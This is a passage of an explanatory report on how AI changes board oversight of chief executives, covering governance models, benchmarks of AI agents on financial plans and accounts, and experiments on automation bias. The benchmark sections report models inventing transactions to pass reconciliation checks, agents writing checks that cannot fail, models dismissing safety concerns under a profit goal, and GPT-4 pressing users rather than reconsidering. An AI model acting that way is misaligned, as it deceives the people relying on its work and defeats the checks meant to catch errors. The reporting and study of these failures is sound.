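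She is no better off, because lower pay exactly offsets the extra job security. Her expected total pay over the two periods of the model falls by about 10% in this example.

On these new terms, she still takes every failed deal to the board, so the number of board consultations doesn't change. But the board is much weaker because she could have gone to the AI instead. The effect would therefore be hard to detect with a survey of how often executives use AI.

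### Weaker monitoring and company value

The table applies the paper's formulas to the same illustrative values. Company value is expected profit over both periods, measured in units of one successful deal.

| Case | Success bonus | Monitoring intensity π | Company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.040 | 0.50 | 1.565 |
| AI as solver only (κ = 0.36) | 0.029 | 0.15 | 1.561 |
| AI as tool only (α = 1.5) | 0.030 | 0.38 | 1.704 |
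| Both | 0.025 | 0.13 | 1.697 |

Monitoring and the bonus fall in every case with AI, but company value can rise or fall. AI that acts as an independent solver lowers it, because the company keeps weak chief executives it would otherwise replace and gets nothing in return. AI that serves as a tool for the chief executive raises it, because she assesses more deals correctly and costs less to motivate. Monitoring falls with a tool because the smaller bonus again gives her less to gain from the board's advice. It falls even though a better tool makes replacing a failed chief executive more valuable, because someone who fails despite good software probably knows very little.

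In this example, weaker monitoring reduces company value by about 0.2%, while the tool adds about 9%. The inputs are invented, so the exact percentages mean little, but the example shows that monitoring can fall a lot without reducing company value much.

The results also depend on several conditions:

- Dismissal must be worth more to shareholders than B, but not by too much. If it is worth less, they want no monitoring even without AI. If it is worth far more, they keep the strictest possible board and pay her enough to consult it anyway. The formulas then imply that a somewhat better AI solver raises her bonus.
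- Something must limit severance pay. Otherwise the company could compensate her for losing the job, and she would have no reason to hide her failures from a strict board. Ferreira and Li point to American tax penalties and to proxy advisers, the firms that recommend to investors how to vote, which object to generous exit packages. They also show that a limit can arise because large payoffs attract unqualified applicants, a problem that AI may worsen by making expertise easier to fake.
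- The AI must remain a worse adviser than the board. Once κ exceeds 1 − η (0.6 in the example), she has no reason to ask directors.
- A person must still do the work of finding deals. If AI could find some by itself, pay and monitoring would rise at first, because shareholders would have to pay her more to search herself instead of leaving the search to the AI. Once AI found enough deals, shareholders would stop paying her to search, and both would fall to zero.

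The model also assumes that if the chief executive doesn't ask for help, the board never learns about the deal and she goes ahead on her own. This limits how well the model fits the acquisition case, because a real board would have to approve a purchase of 1,800m. The model better describes the earlier stage, when she decides whether to discuss a half-formed idea with directors. Ferreira gives the example of a chief executive who would once have relied on directors' experience to think through an acquisition's strategic fit and risks, and who now gets scenarios and comparisons from AI. Directors still see the proposal, but later and in finished form, when it is harder to change.

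No one has yet tested the prediction that AI makes boards less independent. A test would have to separate the chief executive's own use of AI from the rest of the company's because, as Ferreira and Li caution, if all employees use more AI, the resulting productivity gains could also change pay and boards.

### If directors use AI too

In this model, directors gain nothing from consulting the same independent solver, because their own judgment is better. A tool that improves their advice helps, because it gives the chief executive more reason to ask for that advice. If AI raised the value of board help from 0.6 to 0.7 in the example with κ = 0.36, monitoring could rise from 0.15 to 0.21, still far below the original 0.5.

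Monitoring also fails to recover if AI improves the board's advice by exactly as much as it improves the chief executive's alternative. The board's advantage as an adviser is unchanged, but the chief executive's bonus still falls, so she gains less from consulting directors, and shareholders must again choose a friendlier board. AI would have to help directors considerably more than executives to reverse the effect. Ferreira thinks this unlikely because chief executives work with AI every day, whereas most independent directors are part-time. But directors who lack the time to read their board packs may have more to gain from each hour of help. The model doesn't specify the size of either gain.

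Faster checking is a more promising remedy. In an appendix, Ferreira and Li consider a chief executive who has time to verify the AI's answer before deciding whether to go to the board. She tries the AI first and brings directors only the deals it couldn't solve. With κ = 0.36, these are the 32% calculated above. Because she has already tried the AI on these deals, she can no longer use it as a private alternative to the board. With a weaker AI, κ = 0.2, monitoring intensity is 0.42 if she can check the answer and 0.28 if she can't. However, weak chief executives whose problems the AI happens to solve look just like good ones and keep their jobs.

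Both remedies have a limit, because a company that can rescue most failed deals gains little from replacing the person who failed. In the example, shareholders would give up on dismissal once the board's help was worth more than about 0.71 or, with fast checking, once κ passed 0.28.

### Better data for a biased executive

In Ferreira and Li's model, the chief executive wants the deal to succeed and hides only her own weakness. Chen and Han (2026) study a chief executive who also wants the wrong deals. According to Ferreira and Li's summary, Chen and Han's working paper *When Corporate AI Adoption Backfires* treats AI as a source of more detailed and precise data, which gives a biased chief executive more room for biased decisions. Companies can limit the damage by changing her contract, but this is costly, and adopting AI may reduce profits overall.

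More precise data can lead an executive to make decisions that are worse for shareholders. Suppose a chief executive enjoys running a larger company and will accept a loss to shareholders of up to 15m on any acquisition. Her staff can estimate only that the possible targets would lose shareholders an average of 20m each, so she buys none. An AI system then estimates each target separately and correctly finds that half would lose 10m and half 30m. She now buys the first half, and shareholders lose 10m on each.

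In another theoretical paper, *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026), better information can worsen a biased person's decisions unless the organisation also controls the bias, and control is most valuable in borderline cases. A company may therefore gain more from spending on governance than on more analytics. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), also theoretical, models a principal who can either act on an algorithm's prediction or pass it to an agent with different interests. In this model, simple policies that seem likely to improve decisions can leave the principal worse off.

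Even when a forecast is accurate, directors need to know which deals management looked at and rejected, because management can justify a biased choice with figures that are all correct.

### Who should decide last?

*Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) examines how to order people and machines when several of them review the same decision. Each reviewer can correct mistakes but may also introduce new ones. Zhong shows that the reviewers who correct the most mistakes relative to the new ones they introduce should come last.

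Suppose 30% of acquisition plans contain a serious error. An AI checker corrects 80% of the faulty plans but spoils 10% of the sound ones. The board corrects 50% of the faulty plans and spoils 1% of the sound ones. If the board reviews first and the AI second, about 11.6% of plans end up wrong, compared with 7.4% if the AI reviews first. The AI should go first, even though it catches more errors, because the board can then correct some of the errors the AI introduces.

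The answer depends on these error rates, and a machine that rarely introduces errors would go last. Ferreira and Li read Zhong's model as implying that AI is typically best as the final decision-maker. Company law supports the opposite order, because directors have to exercise their own judgment whatever the error rates are. A board could partly reconcile the two by having an accurate system check the plan after directors have formed a view and before they vote. Directors would then be the last reviewers, whose main task in Zhong's model is to avoid adding new mistakes, so they would need a good reason to depart from a sound plan.

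Zhong also finds that people in early layers put in relatively little effort, which would be a concern if analysts expect a capable system to review their forecast later. The ranking is about accuracy, so a board can't use it to judge how far to trust a manager who would gain from a wrong answer. The example also treats the reviewers' mistakes as independent, which is doubtful if similar AI systems write and check the plan.

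### Does AI narrow the information gap?

Other writers expect AI to strengthen boards. Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, argue that AI could change how boards process information and interact with management. If directors can do more of their own analysis, the board's job becomes harder to separate from management's. *AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that AI could finally let boards exercise the informed and independent oversight that the law intends. Jørgensen expects AI to reduce information asymmetry and suggests that directors could monitor risks and performance in real time instead of waiting for periodic reviews.

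The two sides make different assumptions about where directors' information comes from. On the optimistic view, much of what directors need is already in board papers, company data or public sources, and AI can supply the time and skill they lack to analyse it. In Ferreira and Li's model, only the chief executive knows that she found a deal and couldn't assess it, so directors depend on her to tell them. Both problems appear in the acquisition case, where a director's AI tool could test the growth rate but not find the omitted contract renewal.

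Work by Ferreira and Li suggests that connecting the directors' tool to the company's own records may not solve this. They examine a version of the idea in which the board has some chance of discovering the chief executive's problem by itself, and find that this has no effect on monitoring or pay. Whether the board discovers the problem or she asks for help, it works on the deal and may dismiss her. Being found out is no worse for her than coming forward, so the risk of it doesn't make her any more willing to consult a strict board. By the same formula, only certain discovery would change the result, because she would then have nothing left to hide.

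The result would change if hiding a problem carried its own penalty. Ferreira and Li acknowledge this but exclude such penalties because strategic problems are too complex to define in a contract beforehand. Directors' duties are broad enough to cover some of these problems. The Australian court penalised Star's chief executive and general counsel partly for failing to tell the board what they knew. An AI system that helps directors establish what management knew, and when, could therefore do more good than the model predicts. It would help most with facts that appear in company records, such as a contract date or an auditor's warning, and least with a chief executive's private doubts about a deal.

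### What the models leave out

In Ferreira and Li's model, the AI can fail, but it never misleads anyone. Everyone knows how capable it is, and the chief executive always finds out when her own assessment is wrong. In practice, a chief executive might accept a fluent but mistaken valuation from an AI and see no reason to ask for help. The board would then be wrong to take her silence as a sign of competence. Experiments can measure how often AI systems make such errors and how often people accept them.

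*Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* models what companies disclose to outsiders who use AI to process the disclosures. The AI sometimes produces a "hallucination", a false statement unrelated to the company's actual condition. Companies in the model respond by withholding more, because hallucinations make it harder for readers to tell that a company has kept something back. Readers who know about hallucinations also give less credit for moderately good news, so companies have less reason to disclose it. Similarly, directors who know that their summary tool sometimes drops items may no longer take a missing risk as a sign that management hid it.

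Instructions can also slant AI output even when no one intends to deceive the board. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models given a profit goal became more likely to dismiss safety concerns. The effect appeared only when the warning signs were ambiguous, and each trial used a single document in a simplified corporate setting. But ambiguous warnings most need a person's attention, and a system that filters reports for the board could remove them before any director sees them.

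In Aghion and Tirole's older model, nothing goes ahead when neither the board nor the chief executive knows which project is good, as in 16% of cases in the example above. The model doesn't account for the possibility that a company uses AI to produce a complete investment case anyway. Directors may take that case as evidence that management has done the analysis, and management may take the board's approval as evidence that the plan is sound.

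## Tests of AI systems on financial plans and accounts

An AI system that prepares a financial plan usually works as an agent, meaning a language model that can open files, run code and edit spreadsheets over many steps without a person directing each one. It gathers data from company records and public sources, sets assumptions, writes the formulas or code that turn them into yearly figures, and drafts the text that explains the result. A different error can enter at each step:

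- Data: the system takes a figure from the wrong document, or misses a document altogether.
- Assumptions: a growth rate has nothing behind it except that similar plans often contain a similar number.
- Formulas: a formula is wrong, and the spreadsheet calculates the wrong thing exactly.
- Text: the explanation gives reasons that played no part in the calculation, or leaves out a doubt that matters.

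### One formula, two valuations

Suppose the target in the acquisition case will generate 100m of cash next year, and that this amount then grows at a constant rate g forever. Cash that arrives later is worth less today. With a discount rate of 8%, the valuation divides each year's cash by 1.08 for every year of waiting:

100/1.08 + 100(1 + g)/1.08² + 100(1 + g)²/1.08³ + …

If g is below 8%, this sum equals 100/(0.08 − g). At 2% growth the target is worth 1,667m, so the price of 1,800m looks too high. At 3% it is worth 2,000m and the same price looks cheap, although every formula is correct in both cases.

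The valuation equals the price at growth of about 2.44%. Around that point, each tenth of a percentage point changes the valuation by roughly 32m. Either growth rate would look normal in a board paper. Most real plans forecast the first five or ten years separately and use this formula only for later years, which often make up most of the value.

An arithmetic error or a source error could tip the decision too. If the evidence supports 100m of cash and 2% growth, so that the correct value is 1,667m, each of the following mistakes would make the price look acceptable:

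| Type of error | Example | Resulting value | Can a reader of the finished paper see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | The formula discounts every year's cash by one year too few | 1,800m | Only if the paper shows the inputs and the method, so that the reader can recalculate |
| Source error | The system starts from 110m, which includes a one-off tax refund of 10m | 1,833m | No, the reader would need the target's accounts |
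| Unsupported assumption | The system uses 3% growth without evidence for more than 2% | 2,000m | The reader can see the rate if the paper prints it, but has to ask what supports it |

### Building a financial model from scratch

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding recent benchmark, mainly tests the formula step. Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks, which include company valuations, debt schedules and linked forecasts of a company's main financial statements. Each agent receives a workbook containing instructions, data, assumptions and questions, and has to build the rest. The longest task would take a modeller with at least three years' experience an estimated 33 hours.

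To pass a task, an agent must answer every question in it correctly and meet nearly all of more than a hundred other criteria. Many of these cover things a reviewer needs, such as stated units and key assumptions gathered in one place. Others cover house style, such as right-aligned numbers. Fixed rules check the answers and 19 of the other criteria, and a language model judges the remaining 109.

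OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the company's GPT-6 Astra model, passed 16% of the tasks, the highest score among more than 20 agents. Many weaker agents passed none.

The 16% understates how often the figures are right, because a workbook with correct answers can fail on presentation. On accuracy alone, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45% of the hardest group. But a workbook can pass despite a few violations, and the judge missed about 11% of the violations in the 12 workbooks that experts also graded. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat the pass rates as upper bounds.

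They also looked at why answers were wrong. Agents misread the instructions in 44% of the failures, for example by paying a full monthly salary twice a month. Another 28% showed a lack of professional judgment. One agent, for instance, compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. Unfinished or broken files accounted for 15%, and mistakes in building the model for 11%. In the last 2%, the agent accepted an implausible result. One let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market look about 50 times too large.

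Stronger models make far fewer mistakes in building the workbook, but not fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. These two causes account for 85% of the wrong attempts by agents running Claude and GPT models, compared with 52% for the other agents. Recalculating a figure doesn't reveal that its formula calculates the wrong quantity, so anyone reviewing the plan has to know what the figure was supposed to mean.

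One valuation task, called DayMonthYear, shows how such errors arise. The agent has to forecast a company's accounts day by day for ten years, value the company and answer 130 questions. No single calculation is hard, but leaving an expense out of one day's cash makes the figures for every later day wrong. The agent can also value the company on the wrong date, because Excel's standard present-value function gives the value on 31 December 2026 and the task requires it on 20 July 2027. In the acquisition case, missing those 201 days would understate the 1,667m valuation by about 72m, and the result would still look reasonable.

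Only one agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 running in the company's Cowork application, answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed the task because its financial model had fixed dates and broke when key inputs changed substantially. A director who wanted to see the acquisition forecast at half the assumed growth rate might get nothing usable from such a model, even if every number in the board paper was right.

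Seven agents answered one DayMonthYear question with the balance of the company's share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the year's cash movement, 26.4 million. If a finance department asks a second AI system to confirm the first one's figure, the two could therefore agree on a wrong answer.

Earlier benchmarks of similar work also found low success rates. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026) reported a best score of 24.0% on 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. *BankerToolBench* (2026) concluded that the systems it tested were not reliable enough for banks to delegate real work to them. Those tests used models that are now at least one generation old, and the tasks and pass rules differ too much between benchmarks for the percentages to show a trend.

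Companies' real files are messier than a prepared workbook. In *Finch*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues took 172 workflows from the spreadsheets and emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and of several financial institutions. The workflows include budgeting, searching across files and reporting. GPT 5.1 Pro, the best performer *Finch* singles out, averaged 16.8 minutes per workflow and passed 38.4% of them.

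### Keeping the accounts

A financial plan takes its starting figures from the accounts, so a bookkeeping error carries into the forecast. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. The tasks include reconciling two sets of records, posting transactions and explaining differences between actual results and the budget. Mercor, which develops AI benchmarks, built the test with the finance-software company Ramp.

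Experts wrote an average of about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Claude Fable 5, the best model, met an average of 56.4% of them. Each model tried every task eight times. The highest share of tasks any model solved at least once was 21.5%, and the highest share any model solved all eight times was 2.6%. Requiring eight successes is a strict test, since a system that is right 90% of the time would succeed on all eight attempts only 43% of the time. But it is closer to what a company needs from monthly accounts, where nobody knows in advance which attempt will be right.

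The scores are low partly because Benchek and colleagues selected companies whose tasks three leading models had done badly on. The nine models they tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra, so the types of failure may be more informative than the totals. The three best models seldom had trouble finding the right documents or using the software. In one example, Claude Fable 5 released a restricted balance of $15,000 because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission, an error that checking the calculation would not have revealed.

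In a practice task from the same benchmark, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense, although its own policy required it to record them as costs advanced for a client. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared the client-advance ledger with the general ledger, found zero in both, and reported that they reconciled. The ledgers matched because the fees were missing from both, so the match hid the mistake.

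Two other benchmarks found the same pattern of correct amounts and wrong records. In one part of *FinBalance* (2026), a test on synthetic company documents, 52% of the journal entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong supporting documents. Explicitly pressing the models to cite correctly changed this rate by only 1.4 percentage points. A director who checks the reference for such an entry finds a document that doesn't support the number. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, includes failures that leave the total balance correct but violate the recipients' entitlements or the approval rules.

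Models do much better on short, well-defined tasks. In *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, the accounting-software vendor DualEntry gave 19 models 101 questions on everyday work such as classifying transactions, and the best scored 66.0%. DualEntry reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.1% in a later round. It says only that conditions were identical within a round, so changes to the test may explain some of the increase. It also has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, a model can plausibly answer nine in ten bookkeeping questions correctly and fail at most long tasks, because a long task has many steps that all have to be right.

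### Invented transactions

In summer 2025 Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, which tested whether errors build up over time. Models had to close the books of a real software company month by month for a year, and Penrose compared their balances with those of human accountants. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were typically within 1% after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, and then struggled to correct their own entries.

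Some of the trouble came from accrual accounting, which records income when the company earns it rather than when the money arrives. A customer who pays 12,000 in January for a year's subscription adds 1,000 to each month's income. Tammy Lee, in *AI In Accounting* (2025), a summary for clients of an accounting firm, writes that the models tended to fall back on recording income when the cash arrived. In this example, they would show all 12,000 in January and nothing from that customer for the rest of the year. A planner who used those months to estimate growth would start from distorted figures.

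The models had to pass a reconciliation check, and they often passed with incorrect books. Penrose explained, in a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion that the website frontpage reproduces, that a model can pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. One commenter pointed out that human bookkeepers also make up entries, which accountants call "plugs", to force accounts to balance.

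It is unclear whether newer models still invent transactions. None of the 2026 benchmarks described above repeats the year-long test, and *APEX-Accounting* covers each company at only one month-end, so a mistake can't carry over into the next month. In the examples Benchek and colleagues published, models mostly misuse real figures, but the researchers also say that models still need to learn to refuse to post entries that the evidence doesn't support.

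More general evidence, not specific to accounts, suggests that the tendency has not disappeared. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that recent models often get around the rules users give them, and that a model told not to fabricate research results may do so anyway.

The agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested in 2026 built checks that could hardly fail. In one workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then added a check that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, as an average always does. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, the main error flag could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. These agents invented no data, but someone who sees a row of green checks in an appendix may reasonably think that the plan has passed a test.

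### Forecasts that lean on the latest figures

The benchmarks mostly give the agent its assumptions, but research on forecasting by language models gives some idea of what happens when a model has to make its own. In September 2024, Chen, Green and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank them for the following week (*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, 2024). They repeated this for more than a thousand contests that people had already entered on a website.

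Shares that have just risen tend to fall back slightly over the next week, but both GPT-4o and the human players forecast that recent performance would continue. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, while people gave it about three times the weight. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed similar patterns in forecasts for the whole American market. Telling the model to watch for the bias did not remove it, and the most successful prompt reduced it by about 30%.

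A similar tendency could determine whether the acquisition looks worth its price. Suppose the target's sales grew by 1%, 2%, 2%, 2% and then 5% over five years. The simple average is 2.4%, which gives a value of 1,786m, just below the price. A forecast that puts half the weight on the last year gives 3.4% and a value of about 2,160m. A person would want to know whether the fifth year's growth came from a lasting change or from one large order that arrived early.

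Chen and colleagues checked whether the bias was specific to shares by labelling the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow. The results hardly changed, which suggests that GPT-4o paid little attention to what the numbers represented. This doesn't prove that models misjudge actual cash flows, because the numbers were still share returns. Giving more weight to a company's recent years can be sensible, since growth often persists for a while.

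The forecasts were also too optimistic. Across 500 monthly forecasts for individual shares, GPT-4o expected an average return of 2.0%, compared with 1.38% in the past data and an actual average of 1.12%. Chen and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the actual return 80% of the time, and the ranges did so 69% of the time. The paper's 2024 version, which used a larger sample, reported 76.9% and concluded that language models judged risk better than people. The later version is less favourable but still finds the ranges better than those of finance chiefs in earlier surveys.

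All three models date from 2025 or earlier. An agent that runs a statistical forecast in code may behave differently from a model that answers directly, and nobody has published a comparable test of the agents that companies now use for planning. The study is a reason to ask how a current system arrived at a growth rate, but it can't be used to estimate how wrong that rate will be.

### How often people get it wrong

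People often make errors in spreadsheets, so the standard for AI systems to beat is not high. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii reviewed decades of spreadsheet audits and experiments and found that auditors had discovered errors in nearly 90% of the spreadsheets they examined. The error rate per formula was only a few percent or less, but even at 1%, a result that depends on 100 separate formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Many such errors are too small to change a decision.

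Poeltl and colleagues use a case from 2008 to explain why their benchmark grades clarity as well as accuracy. By their account, when Barclays bought assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers, it took on 179 more assets than it had intended because of how a junior associate handled an unclear spreadsheet.

Few studies directly compare people and AI on the same planning task. *MBABench-2.0* estimates how long a person would need but does not report how well a person would score, and some experienced modellers would presumably fail its pass rule. *FrontierFinance* (2026) compares agents with human experts on both time and quality, using valuation, merger and lending models. Without such comparisons, a company can conclude from a 16% pass rate that it should not use the output unchecked, but it cannot tell whether its own analysts would do better under the same rules.

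Field evidence on accountants who work with AI is more encouraging. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, first circulated in 2025, Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied firms that use AI bookkeeping software. Public Accountant reports that users finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to client communication and quality checks, and kept ledgers with 12% more detail. Quality did not fall. Benchek and colleagues report that the 277 accountants surveyed for the study said their work was better but worried about data security and their jobs.

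The field study is consistent with the benchmarks, which measure what a system produces when nobody corrects it. In the study, accountants used part of the time the software saved them to check its work. Accountants who adopt such software may also have been more efficient to begin with. And bookkeeping errors are easier to detect than planning errors, because a bank statement or an invoice can show within weeks that an entry is wrong.

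### Tasks with an answer key

Benchmarks can make AI look worse at planning than it would be in a company. Their creators favour hard tasks because a test that every model passes is of little use for ranking them. An agent also usually gets no feedback from a colleague before its work is graded, whereas a finance department can send a draft back. Separate experiments with human reviewers test how reliably people notice errors in AI drafts.

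Benchmarks also don't test the choice of assumptions, to which the acquisition decision is most sensitive. *MBABench-2.0* provides the assumptions with the task, so an agent could score 100% without choosing between 2% and 3% growth. No answer key could settle that choice when the board votes, because the board learns how fast the target grows only over the following years. Even then, one disappointing year doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable.

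*APEX-Accounting* supplies all the files needed to solve each task and excludes tasks that require asking a person for information. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out a skill accountants use constantly. Such a benchmark can show whether an agent overlooks a customer contract in a folder, but not whether the agent, or the analyst using it, would think to call the sales director about a contract missing from the folder.

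Unlike the person giving instructions in a benchmark, a chief executive who wants to make the acquisition cares what the answer is. AI makes it easy to run a forecast repeatedly, and the gap between 21.5% and 2.6% in *APEX-Accounting* shows how much the results of identical attempts can vary. If eight runs of the acquisition forecast produced growth rates between 1.8% and 3.2%, the valuations would range from 1,613m to 2,083m, and management could put the highest one in the board pack without altering any figures. Directors would need to know about the other seven runs to see that management had chosen the most favourable one.

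## Experiments on people and simulated boards judging AI analysis

If management puts the most favourable of its eight forecasts in the board pack, the finance department and the directors may still notice that 3.2% growth is hard to justify. They are less likely to do so if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists studied this tendency in pilots and other users of automated aids long before language models existed. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An analyst commits the first kind of error by entering 3% growth because a model proposed it, although the target has never grown by more than 2%. A director commits the second by never asking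 about the customer contract because the AI summary leaves it out.

A director who accepts figures from a system that is usually right will usually be right too, so relying on AI is not in itself a mistake. To measure the harm from relying on it, researchers need to give people a task with a known answer and randomly assign only some of them to use AI.

### Managers forecasting Nvidia's share price

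For *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia one month ahead. Çelebi (2025) describes the procedure in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants each made a private forecast after seeing a chart of the recent price, which had risen a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share with colleagues in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone submitted a second forecast.

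The two groups had started from similar expectations. After consulting ChatGPT, participants raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who had talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original forecasts, while the discussion group's revisions proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion group became less likely to do so.

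The change in optimism is a more reliable result than the difference in accuracy, which depends on what the share price did afterwards. All the participants were forecasting the same share, so if Nvidia had jumped, the more optimistic group might well have been more accurate. Decimals are a crude measure of confidence, since someone who copies a figure from ChatGPT copies its decimals too. There was also no third group whose members reconsidered their forecasts alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from ChatGPT and how much from the colleagues.

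Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that ChatGPT extended the past rise into the future. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4o's share forecasts. Balsinde (2026), summarising a talk by the finance researcher Clifton Green, reports that models largely show such investor biases even though they demonstrate knowledge of the concepts. A director therefore can't conclude that a system has avoided a bias just because it can explain that bias correctly. The ChatGPT in this experiment, a version from 2025 or earlier, also had no live market data, which a current system can normally look up.

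Directors talk to each other, so the ChatGPT group is more like a director preparing alone before a meeting than a board. If the discussion group's result holds more widely, the meeting could undo some of the harm from preparing with AI, unless the directors have all read the same AI summary. The experiment did not test people who consulted ChatGPT and then talked to colleagues, although the article recommends this.

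### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

In the best-known experiment on professionals, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 people at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2023. One group of consultants worked without AI, a second used OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts. The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) revisits it.

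On a product-innovation exercise, which GPT-4 handled well, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. The other exercise was a brand strategy case, in which consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle hints in interview notes. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed what the interviews implied. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who used it and 60% of those who had also received the introduction to prompting.

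This exercise resembles the acquisition case, where the target's past sales are in a spreadsheet but the most important fact, the contract renewal, may appear only in notes from a conversation with the sales director. The consultants had both kinds of source and could solve the exercise, but many of those with AI adopted GPT-4's conclusion instead.

On a case like this, an AI has to be right at least 47% of the time for consultants to do as well with it as without it. This estimate generously assumes that every consultant answers correctly whenever the AI does. A correct analysis then adds at most 15.5 percentage points to the 84.5% success rate of consultants working alone, while a wrong one lowers it by 13.9 points. For consultants who received the prompting introduction, a wrong analysis lowered the success rate by 24.5 points, so the AI would have to be right at least 61% of the time.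 The AI has to be more reliable when people are already good at a task, because a correct analysis can add less.

We can't tell from a single case how often this happens. Newer models might well find the hint in the interviews, and better models would make such cases rarer, but the consultants had no indication of which of the two exercises GPT-4 was bad at. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary of AI ability the "jagged technological frontier". A finance department has the same difficulty as the consultants when its system builds nine workbooks correctly and uses the wrong valuation date in the tenth.

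### What happens when people push back

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the earlier study, examined what happened when BCG consultants questioned GPT-4 about answers they doubted. The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that 244 consultants took part. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, focuses on the 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's answers and reports 4,339 logged prompts.

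GPT-4 seldom reconsidered its recommendations when consultants questioned them. At first, it supplied more statistics to support a recommendation. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to try harder, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of arguments about its credibility, its logic and its partnership with the user. Randazzo says such an exchange is likely to end with the person either persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output.

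Walsh's account gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong answer after challenging it, so the study is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how people responded. There is also no comparison with human experts, many of whom defend their conclusions when questioned. The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that the study used a 2023 model, and doubts that such a business case has one correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 may sometimes have been defending a reasonable view.

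Even so, the replies show why a finance chief can't verify a growth rate by asking the model whether it is sure. The model can easily produce a second paragraph of reasons, which looks much the same whether the rate is right or wrong. If the model backs down immediately, that is no more informative, since it might also back down on a correct figure. The analyst has to compare the figure with something outside the conversation, such as the target's accounts.

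### People stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 online participants, on whether people remain willing to admit they don't know something when an AI will answer for them. The experiments used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash model. This willingness matters in analysis because sometimes the most useful thing an analyst can write is that the evidence does not support any particular growth rate.

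The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let them decline any question. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI model would invent answers, and it was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

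Three later experiments added financial incentives for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the last of these experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Study | Money at stake? | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
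| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with AI also gave fewer correct answers, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. Some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

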